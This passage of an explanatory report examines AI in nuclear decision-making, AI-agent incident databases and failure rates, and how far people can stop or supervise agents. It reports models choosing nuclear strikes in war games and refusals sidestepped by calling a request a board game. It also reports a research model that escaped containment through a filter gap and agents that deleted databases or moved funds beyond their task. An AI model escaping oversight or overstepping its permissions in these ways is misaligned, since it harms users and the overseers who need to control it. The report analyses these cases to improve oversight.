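*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

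In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini chose a strike most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely not to escalate at all (58%).

All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time. An official who received cautious advice once therefore could not count on getting the same advice again.

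Unlike in Payne's games, the models in this study answered single questions and had no opponent. Nuclear strikes were much rarer, which suggests that some of the escalation in Payne's games came from competing against an opponent. Neither study included GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

### Is it the model or the game?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the design of the games causes the escalation. They had AI players lead two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The players avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms,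 the dispute escalated to nuclear strikes.

They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't say which difference from earlier studies mattered. Still, their explanation fits Payne's games, where one side had the role of aggressor and territory decided the winner. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the model also seems to matter. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one of those games, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, while Claude and Gemini came close to all-out war in the same scenario. The models in the Jensen study also differed widely on identical questions.

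The objection also isn't very reassuring. Armies have objectives and often deadlines, so an AI adviser in a real crisis would probably receive the kind of instruction that triggered the strikes.

Models may also be repeating patterns in their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings that are missing from the training data. League and Dawson saw an extreme case in a set of Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

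Panda and Reddie conclude that such games show how models behave but little about how people would. That is a good reason not to use the games to predict what people would do in a crisis. It matters less if the goal is to learn what advice a model would give, although a model that draws its answers from history would give poor advice in a crisis without precedent.

The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues found that seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three chose them more often when the text said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on a contest in which launching was always the winning move. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese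 than in English.

Several of those models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was framed as a move in a board game. So a model may behave worse in a game than it would in a real situation. A military planner could also get past a refusal unintentionally by calling the task an exercise.

Some researchers see less danger of runaway escalation. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and most often ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. These outcomes are less alarming than all-out war, but they still involve the use of nuclear weapons.

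### How advice can become a decision

No state is known to let a language model order strikes, so the nearer concern is the advice AI gives to the people who do. A separate RAND paper notes that an AI with no connection to nuclear launchers could still advise people on escalation. Payne observes that militaries already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. In 2023, the US Department of Defense tested five language models as military planners in a simulated conflict, according to a press report cited by Rivera and colleagues.

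The case for such help is strongest when time is short. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a president would have only part of that time to decide how to respond. A podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the advocates' view that AI can pick out relevant information, identify threats and list options faster than people can.

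The same shortage of time makes the advice hard to check. Suppose a president has eight minutes to decide and an AI summary offers three military responses. The president makes the decision, but may never consider waiting for a second sensor to confirm the attack, because that wasn't on the list. People also tend to rely too much on a machine's advice, which would make this worse. A rule that every list must include waiting, along with any evidence that the alarm is false, would at least ensure that the president sees the option.

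### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Protocol required the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the launch to his superiors, writes Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours. Petrov instead told them, correctly, that it was a false alarm. The satellites had misidentified sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

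Petrov doubted the warning partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and because ground radar hadn't confirmed the launch. Such alarms are also doubtful in general because real attacks are rare. If a system raises one false alarm a year and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, only about one alarm in a thousand will be real. Software that retaliated after every alarm would probably start a war within a year or two.

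The episode shows that a person can catch a machine's error, but not that people do so reliably. Another officer might have passed the warning on. Even then, war might not have followed, because Petrov's superiors could have doubted the warning too. The evidence is also biased, because we can study only crises that ended without nuclear war, and a nuclear war might have left few historians to study it. Payne raises the same bias about the long record of nuclear restraint.

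Software could also have used Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm. A program can count missiles and check whether radar agrees with the satellites, provided its designers thought of those checks. The Soviet Union and the United States were protected that night because a person had the time and freedom to doubt the alarm before there was a response.

### Promises to keep people in control

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said this in some form: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel, which does not officially confirm that it has nuclear weapons, and North Korea.

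In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, but several nuclear-armed states voted against it. The resolution isn't legally binding.

A government could keep a promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons and still let AI handle most of the steps that lead to it, such as assessing the warning, choosing the targets and listing the options. Other governments would have no easy way to check this. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who had found no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and control.

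The promises also don't cover conventional weapons or cyberattacks, where a flash war would be most likely to begin. Hirsh reports that experts worry that decisions about conventional and nuclear weapons are getting harder to keep separate. If the two navies in the strait also carried nuclear missiles, an automatic strike on a ship's radar could look like preparation for a nuclear attack, even though no machine had made a decision about nuclear weapons.

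*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reports broad support in the General Assembly for action on these weapons. But CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that talks in November 2026 ended with a weakened agreement after opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The agreement left open whether any future limits on the weapons would be legally binding.

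## How often do these failures happen, and do they reach physical infrastructure?

Nobody knows how often AI agents cause unintended harm. Researchers have collected several hundred cases, mostly in software and cloud services. They can't calculate a rate from these because they don't know how many actions agents take or how many failures companies don't disclose. The clearest evidence of physical harm involves vehicles, and there is little evidence from power and water systems.

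### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harm involving any kind of AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. They normally leave out routine downtime, flaws that appeared only in testing and failures that a built-in safeguard stopped. If the hypothetical utility's agent set a pump too high and the pump's own limiter stopped it, the database would have no entry, so it can't show how often safeguards work.

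In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new entries from May to July 2026, compared with 108 in Atherton's count for the three months to January. Many entries concern deepfake scams rather than agents. The AI Incident Database (2026) describes its record as "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality".

The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is much larger because it is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident if harm occurred, a hazard if harm plausibly could have occurred, or neither. The OECD does not verify the articles. It adds new articles to an event for four days, so later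 ones are likely to appear as separate events.

By early October 2026, the OECD's monitor held about 18,100 incidents and hazards. One entry is Anthropic's warning about existential risk in the prospectus for its share sale. The warning hurt nobody, so the total is a poor guide to the amount of harm. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more attention.

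The data-security company Cyera looked for damage caused by AI systems with no attacker involved. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, including database entries, press reports and forum threads. They filtered and grouped the records with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand, leaving 344 verified cases. In one case, a user asked a coding agent to close a single cryptocurrency position, and the agent moved nearly the whole balance, about 1,446 digital dollars, to another account.

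Halamish and Tokarev describe the company's headline figure of 188 in one place as cases of direct harm without an attacker, and in another as cases that involved production systems. Their three categories are weak access controls (59), exposed data (22) and real-world damage (137), which add up to 218, not 188. Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference, though some cases may belong to more than one category. They also include an exposure of 3.7 million customer records from an AI chatbot at Sears, which they trace to a publicly accessible database or connection. The AI Incident Database would probably leave that case out, because its rules exclude leaks caused by ordinary access-control failures.

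Two academic-style studies from 2026 explain their methods more fully. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 events involving AI agents and other autonomous systems. Only 92 were failures without an attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. Another 285 were security flaws that researchers reported or demonstrated, and only five of those harmed anyone. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

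*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 failures between AI systems and the people who used or encountered them. Its broad definition of agents includes chatbots and voice assistants. In 242 of these cases, the system was acting largely on its own.

| Source | What it counts | Size | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm from any AI | 1,505 records in June 2026 | Private failures, and those that safeguards stopped |
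| OECD monitor | Harm and possible harm in the news | About 18,100 in October 2026 | Events that the press did not cover |
| Halamish and Tokarev | Damage to organisations by AI systems | 188 or 344, depending on the definition | Failures that companies kept quiet |
| Kumar and colleagues | Agent failures, attacks and demonstrated flaws | 487, including 92 failures without an attacker | Many events reported only in other languages than English |
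| Wang and colleagues | Failures between people and AI systems | 695, including 242 with high autonomy | Failures entirely among agents, such as many escalation loops |

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

A failure rate is the number of harmful events divided by the number of chances for one to happen. A raw count can't replace it because, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counts depend on how readily people report incidents and how widely they use the AI, as well as how often each use does harm.

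Public evidence can't rule out rates of harm that differ by as much as a factor of 100,000. If the 188 cases were complete and agents had taken a billion actions in the same period, the rate would be one harmful event in 5.3 million actions. With a trillion actions, it would be one in 5.3 billion. With a billion actions but only 1% of harmful events made public, it would be one in 53,000.

The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Wider use could produce more incidents even if agents were becoming safer. For example, if use grew tenfold and incidents fivefold, the rate per use would halve.

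Companies have some of the missing information. For *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), an employee of a large technology company studied the logs of an agent that helped repair databases. The logs covered 27 sessions, about 410 hours and about 3,000 tool calls. A company with such logs could calculate its own failure rate.

One team's logs would still be too small to measure the rate of rare disasters. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 calls has about a 5% chance of making 3,000 calls without doing any damage (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million calls, a company would need about three million calls without a failure.

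Companies have little reason to publish these figures, and few laws make them report failures. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents for some systems, but doesn't require authorities to publish them. California's law covers only a few leading developers and the most severe events, and New York's will do much the same from 2027. As of May 2026, they found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

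The record also depends on who publishes. In the catalogue by Kumar and colleagues, a single security-research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action. Excluding that site's records raises the share involving real harm from 24% to 31%.

Vivid cases can also be counted more than once. The PocketOS deletion appears in the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor, Cyera's research and the study by Wang and colleagues, so adding their totals would count it four times. Kumar and colleagues found 115 duplicates among their first 602 candidates. Halamish and Tokarev list three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. The matching amounts may be a coincidence, or the three incidents may be one story retold with different details.

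Even without duplicates, database entries can cover very different numbers of cases. Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Twelve entries from 2025 represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 harmful conversations, because a few entries summarised many cases.

The overlap between databases gives a rough idea of how many incidents they miss. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two collections. One had 20 and the other had 16, with six in both, for a total of 30 different incidents. If the two collections had been compiled independently, the estimated total number of such incidents would be about 53 (20 × 16 ÷ 6). The real total is probably higher, because both collections rely on published reports and tend to include the same prominent cases. Kumar and colleagues reject this kind of estimate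 for their own sources, because overlap between public sources can't reveal events that nobody disclosed.

A narrower question would be easier to answer. Mengesha and colleagues recommend stating who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For example, a regulator could ask how many of the water utilities that let an AI agent set pump speeds lose pressure each year because of the agent. That would require a list of those utilities and a rule that they report such losses, but not a count of every agent's actions.

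### What companies say about their own agents

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published in October 2026. Seventy per cent said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Their agents may still need approval for some actions, but about three in ten would let an agent change a production system without anyone checking its work.

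About a quarter of the survey's respondents, roughly 275 organisations, said that in the past year an AI had started an action nobody approved. Cyera found 188 cases worldwide in nearly three years. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because an unapproved action need not cause any damage, but they suggest that public databases contain only a small part of what happens.

The survey answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Eighty-four per cent of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Sixty-two per cent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

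These answers come from the people responsible for security, who may be unaware of some failures and reluctant to admit others. The survey also counts organisations with at least one event, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The expert Zorz quotes on the results works for Illumio, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software that limits how far an intruder or a misbehaving program can reach.

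### Was the Oldsmar water plant hacked?

An organisation that can't trace an AI agent's actions may never learn why an action went wrong. A case from a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, shows how hard it can be to find the cause even without AI.

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the plant saw someone log in remotely at about 8 a.m. Colleagues often did this, so the operator took no action. At about 1:30 p.m., the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, rose from 100 to 11,000 parts per million. Water plants use small amounts of lye to control acidity, but large amounts are dangerous. The operator quickly restored the setting.

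The following Monday, the county sheriff announced that someone had apparently tried to do harm, and the story made headlines around the world. The sheriff said the public was never in danger, PBS reported. The water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach customers, and a second chemical check would have caught the change. Early reports suggested that the intruder had used the remote-access program TeamViewer, but investigators never confirmed this.

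Two years later, however, Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager during the incident, called it a "non-event" that staff resolved in two minutes, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). In remarks quoted by ABC Action News, he said the investigation had ended with the assumption that the employee who reported the change had caused it.

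The FBI was more cautious, telling CyberScoop for *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* that it "was not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. This doesn't prove that the employee did it. The Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an industry security group, had suggested a simple explanation early on. If someone meant to change 100 to 110 but left the last two zeros of the old value in place, the box would read 11000.

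The typing error is plausible, but no published evidence confirms it or rules it out, and the sheriff's office still described the case as open in 2023. A log showing whether the change came from the plant's own keyboard or a remote session would have narrowed the possibilities, but it might not have identified the person, since a remote user could have been an employee.

Officials repeatedly cited Oldsmar as a hack when they argued for more spending on cybersecurity, although it is uncertain whether it was one. The plant did have security weaknesses, including an outdated version of Windows, but better passwords would not prevent a typing error. A control system that refused any lye setting above a safe maximum would have blocked the change whether it came from an intruder or from an employee's mistake.

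### One incident, several causes

AI agents add more possible explanations for a failure. If the hypothetical utility's agent damaged a pump by running it too fast, investigators would need different records to test each of the five routes to harm.

| Possible route | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | A command from an unfamiliar address, with no matching step in the agent's own log |
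| Bad update | A change of software, model or standing instructions just before the fault, and similar faults at other customers |
| Misread instruction | The exact wording of the request, what the agent had read, and a plan that differs from what the supervisor meant |
| Excess permissions | The agent's permissions at that moment, compared with what the job needed |
| Escalation loop | Commands from both utilities' agents, with clocks accurate enough to show which responded to which |

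Several of these causes may be present at once. A supervisor could give an unclear instruction to an agent that had just received a faulty update and had access to too many pumps. It would then be more useful to ask which changes would have prevented the damage than to ask which problem was "the cause".

Incident databases often have to choose one category for a failure even when more than one applies. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, while the company's founder emphasized the permissions on the agent's token. Wang and colleagues cite the case as a failure that left no time to intervene, and all three descriptions fit. The OECD entry also reports significant data loss, although the data was later recovered. The OECD's software writes each summary when it adds an event, which may explain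 why the entry doesn't mention the recovery.

Kumar and colleagues allow several labels for each record, and 350 of the 451 records that fit their list of agent security problems have more than one. Other projects rely on AI to sort incidents, which adds another source of error. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a study of 62 agent failures, reports an agreement score of 0.64 between different models' classifications, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes checking its automatic labels against human reviewers on only ten reports.

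Better classification can't supply missing facts. For 390 of the 487 records in the registry by Kumar and colleagues, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked or failed. Wang and colleagues point out that the two databases they used don't record how much autonomy an AI had, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result.

Investigators could fill some of these gaps if companies had to preserve and share the right records. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a draft of the European Union's code of practice called for AI developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root cause analysis. These reports would go to the authorities and would reach public databases only if the authorities released them.

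### How far has the damage spread?

Most documented damage by agents is to data, software and online services. Of the 137 cases that Halamish and Tokarev classify as real-world damage, 65 involved deleted data or code, 23 involved false or silently corrupted information, and 19 involved lost money. The remaining 30 are in a category that covers both cloud outages and physical disruption, such as robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, so the figures don't show how many were physical.

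Software failures can also affect the physical world through the people who rely on the software. Wang and colleagues describe a bot that controlled work orders, but no machinery, at an Australian telephone company. It repeatedly sent repair technicians and equipment where nobody needed them, even after staff tried to stop it.

Transport has clearer cases of direct control by a learned model, one whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by engineers. In 2016 a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system drove under a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the driver having come to rely on Autopilot over months of uneventful use.

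The catalogue by Kumar and colleagues includes 44 records of physical autonomous systems that don't use generative AI, and 43 of them involved real harm. The catalogue leaves out vehicles that complete their journeys safely, so these figures don't show how often such systems cause harm. Calculating that rate is more feasible in transport than elsewhere, because official crash reports can supply the number of accidents and companies can record the miles driven.

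Comparable cases from power and water are hard to find. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Halamish and Tokarev describe in detail, no learned model damaged a power grid or a water plant. Intruders used ordinary control software in Ukraine and Poland, conventional protective equipment disconnected the data centres in Virginia, and AI did not control the Oldsmar water plant.

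This might be because few plants let AI control their equipment, or because utilities don't publish their failures. The first explanation probably accounts for much of the difference, since AI used near the machinery mostly predicts and advises. But Atherton and McGregor warn that a lack of records is not evidence that a sector has no incidents. A clean record from a period when AI controlled few pumps would also be little help in predicting what will happen if it controls many.

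### Gartner's forecast of an infrastructure shutdown

In February 2026 the research and consulting company Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. It based the warning on how complex AI models are, how hard they are to understand and how quickly changes can spread through connected systems. In IT Brief Australia's *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power* (2026), the Gartner analyst Wam Voster says the cause may be "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal".

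Gartner's example is a power grid that uses a predictive model to balance supply and demand. The model has the wrong settings and misclassifies a normal change in demand as instability. It then cuts off part of the grid or disconnects customers to prevent a collapse that would not have happened. The loss of power disrupts communications and industry, which causes further failures.

Each step is possible, but the example doesn't show how likely the whole sequence is. CybersecAsia notes that the prediction came from a press release, not a study with a fully disclosed method. It also reports critics' concern that such predictions exaggerate AI's role and distract from ordinary problems, such as automated accounts with too many permissions.

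CybersecAsia adds that AI errors alone have rarely caused infrastructure failures. It cites the Colonial Pipeline in the United States, which its operators shut down as a precaution in 2021 after criminals attacked the company's office computers. But one attack without AI is weak evidence of what will happen once more grids use AI. The missing method is the stronger criticism, because nobody outside Gartner can check how it chose the date or how confident it is.

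The G20 includes 19 individual countries, so Gartner's three-year prediction covers 57 country-years. If the chance of such a shutdown were 1% in each country-year, independent of the others, the probability of at least one would be about 44% (1 − 0.99⁵⁷). At 0.1%, it would be about 6%. To be 90% confident in its prediction, Gartner would need to put each country's risk at about 4% a year, which is high for a kind of failure with so little documented history in power and water.

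The prediction would also be hard to judge. Gartner's wording doesn't specify how large or long a shutdown must be, or whether a wrong setting in the AI must be the main cause or only one of several. IT Brief Australia reports that misconfigured AI "could" cause a shutdown, which can hardly turn out to be false, while the wording CybersecAsia quotes is "will". Even after a real blackout, investigators might need years to establish what part the AI played. Two years after the Oldsmar incident, which involved only one changed setting, investigators still had not publicly settled who changed it.

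## Can people step in before the damage is done?

People can stop an AI system in time only if they can notice the problem, decide what to do and shut the system down faster than the harm unfolds. If the hypothetical utility's agent is draining a tank overnight, an engineer has hours to take over. If the agent erases a pump controller's program, the first alert will probably arrive after the program is gone.

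### How long does a stop take?

In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system for stopping the models it runs in its own research. According to *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the models' output also stops if the system itself breaks down.

The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide that it is real. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring software detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model could therefore keep running for an hour after the software detects a problem without anyone breaking the rules.

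An automatic shutdown can also fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in a network filter and used it to consult an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown didn't happen, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

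| Time | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | An agent deletes PocketOS's database | |
| 35 seconds | | OpenAI's system halts a model, counted from the decision |
| 82 seconds | Six short circuits lead data centres in Virginia to disconnect | |
| 13 minutes | E-mini prices fall in the Flash Crash | |
| 18 minutes | | A person at OpenAI acknowledges the September alert |
| 45 minutes | Knight Capital loses more than $460 million | |
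| About 2¾ hours | | Someone at OpenAI stops the model by hand |
| About 3 hours | Cloudflare's outage, until most traffic returns | |
| 12 days | A thief uses Drift's tokens | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke them |

Nobody could have saved PocketOS's database by watching the agent. Even if someone had ordered a halt the moment the agent sent its command, a 35-second shutdown would have finished 26 seconds too late. A faster shutdown might not have helped either, because stopping a model doesn't cancel a command that another company's server has already accepted.

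Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so even a late stop would have saved a lot of money. If someone had acknowledged an alert after 18 minutes and then shut the system down in 35 seconds, the firm would have lost about $190 million, assuming the losses built up evenly.

People can limit harm that accumulates, such as a theft that goes on for days, but they can't interrupt a deletion, a payment or the opening of a breaker once the command has gone out. An organisation has to block such actions beforehand or build in a delay, as Railway did when it began holding deleted volumes for 48 hours. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents can outpace the people monitoring them, and recommend that high-stakes actions require both agreement among several agents and a person's approval.

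### Approving by habit

An approval prompt pauses an agent until a person allows or refuses its next step. This gives the person time to step in, but whether it prevents harm depends on whether they read the prompt.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore tested whether people would refuse a command that they should refuse. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

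Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that uses an AI classifier to look for destructive or out-of-bounds actions blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Adding the testers' judgement to the automated check would have made almost no difference. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116.

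If the utility's agent issued one dangerous command a day among a thousand harmless ones, a reviewer as attentive as the average tester would miss about six of the seven dangerous commands each week. The automated check would miss about one every nine days.

The testers had less to lose than engineers at a real utility, because they were working in a test environment on somebody else's project, and they may have assumed that nothing could break. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, and in August 2026 it announced that the automated check would replace most prompts by default on several of its plans. But users' settings suggest that the habit extends beyond experiments. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users have created a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Most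 of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because nobody assigned users to a method, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

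Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the automated check by inserting dangerous actions into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models using the check. Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage, calls these "big claims". The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, which their designers had tuned against an older Claude model. An attacker who tuned them against the current one might do better.

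### Fewer questions and better ones

People look harder at some requests than at others. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole job, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they see a danger. Still, someone who rejects a plan has usually thought about it, and a plan explains what its commands are for.

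A utility could require staff approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible. If the same share applied to an agent that issues 1,000 commands a day, staff would have to approve eight of them.

The share of irreversible actions is probably higher for a pump agent, because nearly half the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file. A Claude model also classified the calls without seeing everything the customers' systems did afterwards. The utility would have to draw up its own list of irreversible actions, and a mistake in that list could matter more than a careless approval.

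### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users tend to stop approving each step and instead interrupt the agent when something looks wrong. In the same research, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

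Anthropic reasonably takes this as a sign that experienced users are still supervising, but the reasons for the interruptions make it less reassuring. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. These figures don't measure how often anyone caught a dangerous action in time.

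Turn length is another problem. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a supervisor who glances away often looks back after the agent has finished. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early 2026, and few people could watch a screen closely for that long. Interrupting works well when an agent is editing text in the wrong style, but it would not have helped PocketOS.

### Trusting the machine's answer

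Someone who reads every prompt carefully may still approve a mistake because a machine suggested it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists who classified breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Even they misclassified more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion, although they could have checked the suggestion against the image.

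The radiologists' task resembles that of an engineer deciding whether to accept an agent's diagnosis of a faulty pump. An engineer who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the agent's would at least notice when the two differ. This extra step takes time, so it suits decisions about replacing equipment better than responses to a sudden loss of pressure.

False alarms can teach people to ignore a system even when it is right. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of pump faults, gives a false alarm in 1% of normal hours, and a fault occurs once every thousand hours. It would produce about ten false alarms for each real one, and an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right about ten times out of eleven. For this reason, CISA and its partners advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. They also warn that false alarms distract staff and can lead to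 further human error.

### Going back to manual control

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners recommends keeping language models out of safety decisions. It also calls for a person in the loop wherever AI actively controls equipment, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. Where AI changes how equipment runs, the guidance recommends setting points at which a person must step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or two sensors disagree. If people can't stop every error in time, a plant also needs a way to keep running without its AI.

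They also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before the plant switches, and their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass the AI. All of this advice is voluntary.

Conventional automation is the better first choice at the utility. A float switch, which starts a pump whenever the water in a tank drops below a certain mark, reacts within seconds and needs no staff. Manual operation takes longer. If a full tank lasts eight hours and staff need two hours to reach all the pumping stations, they have enough time when the tank is full. But if the agent has been keeping the tank at 15% to save electricity, the water will run out in 72 minutes, before staff can reach all the stations. The utility therefore has to set a minimum tank level that the agent can't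 change, or staff may not have time to take over.

Staff also need to know how to run the pumps by hand. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause workers to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A more reliable agent could make this worse. If it failed once every five years, someone hired last year might have to run a station by hand for the first time during an emergency. The guidance recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including vibration and temperature sensors and their own senses. Regular drills with the agent switched off would also help staff keep their manual skills and show whether the fallback works.

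The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI, which includes safety components in the running of water, gas, heating or electricity supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

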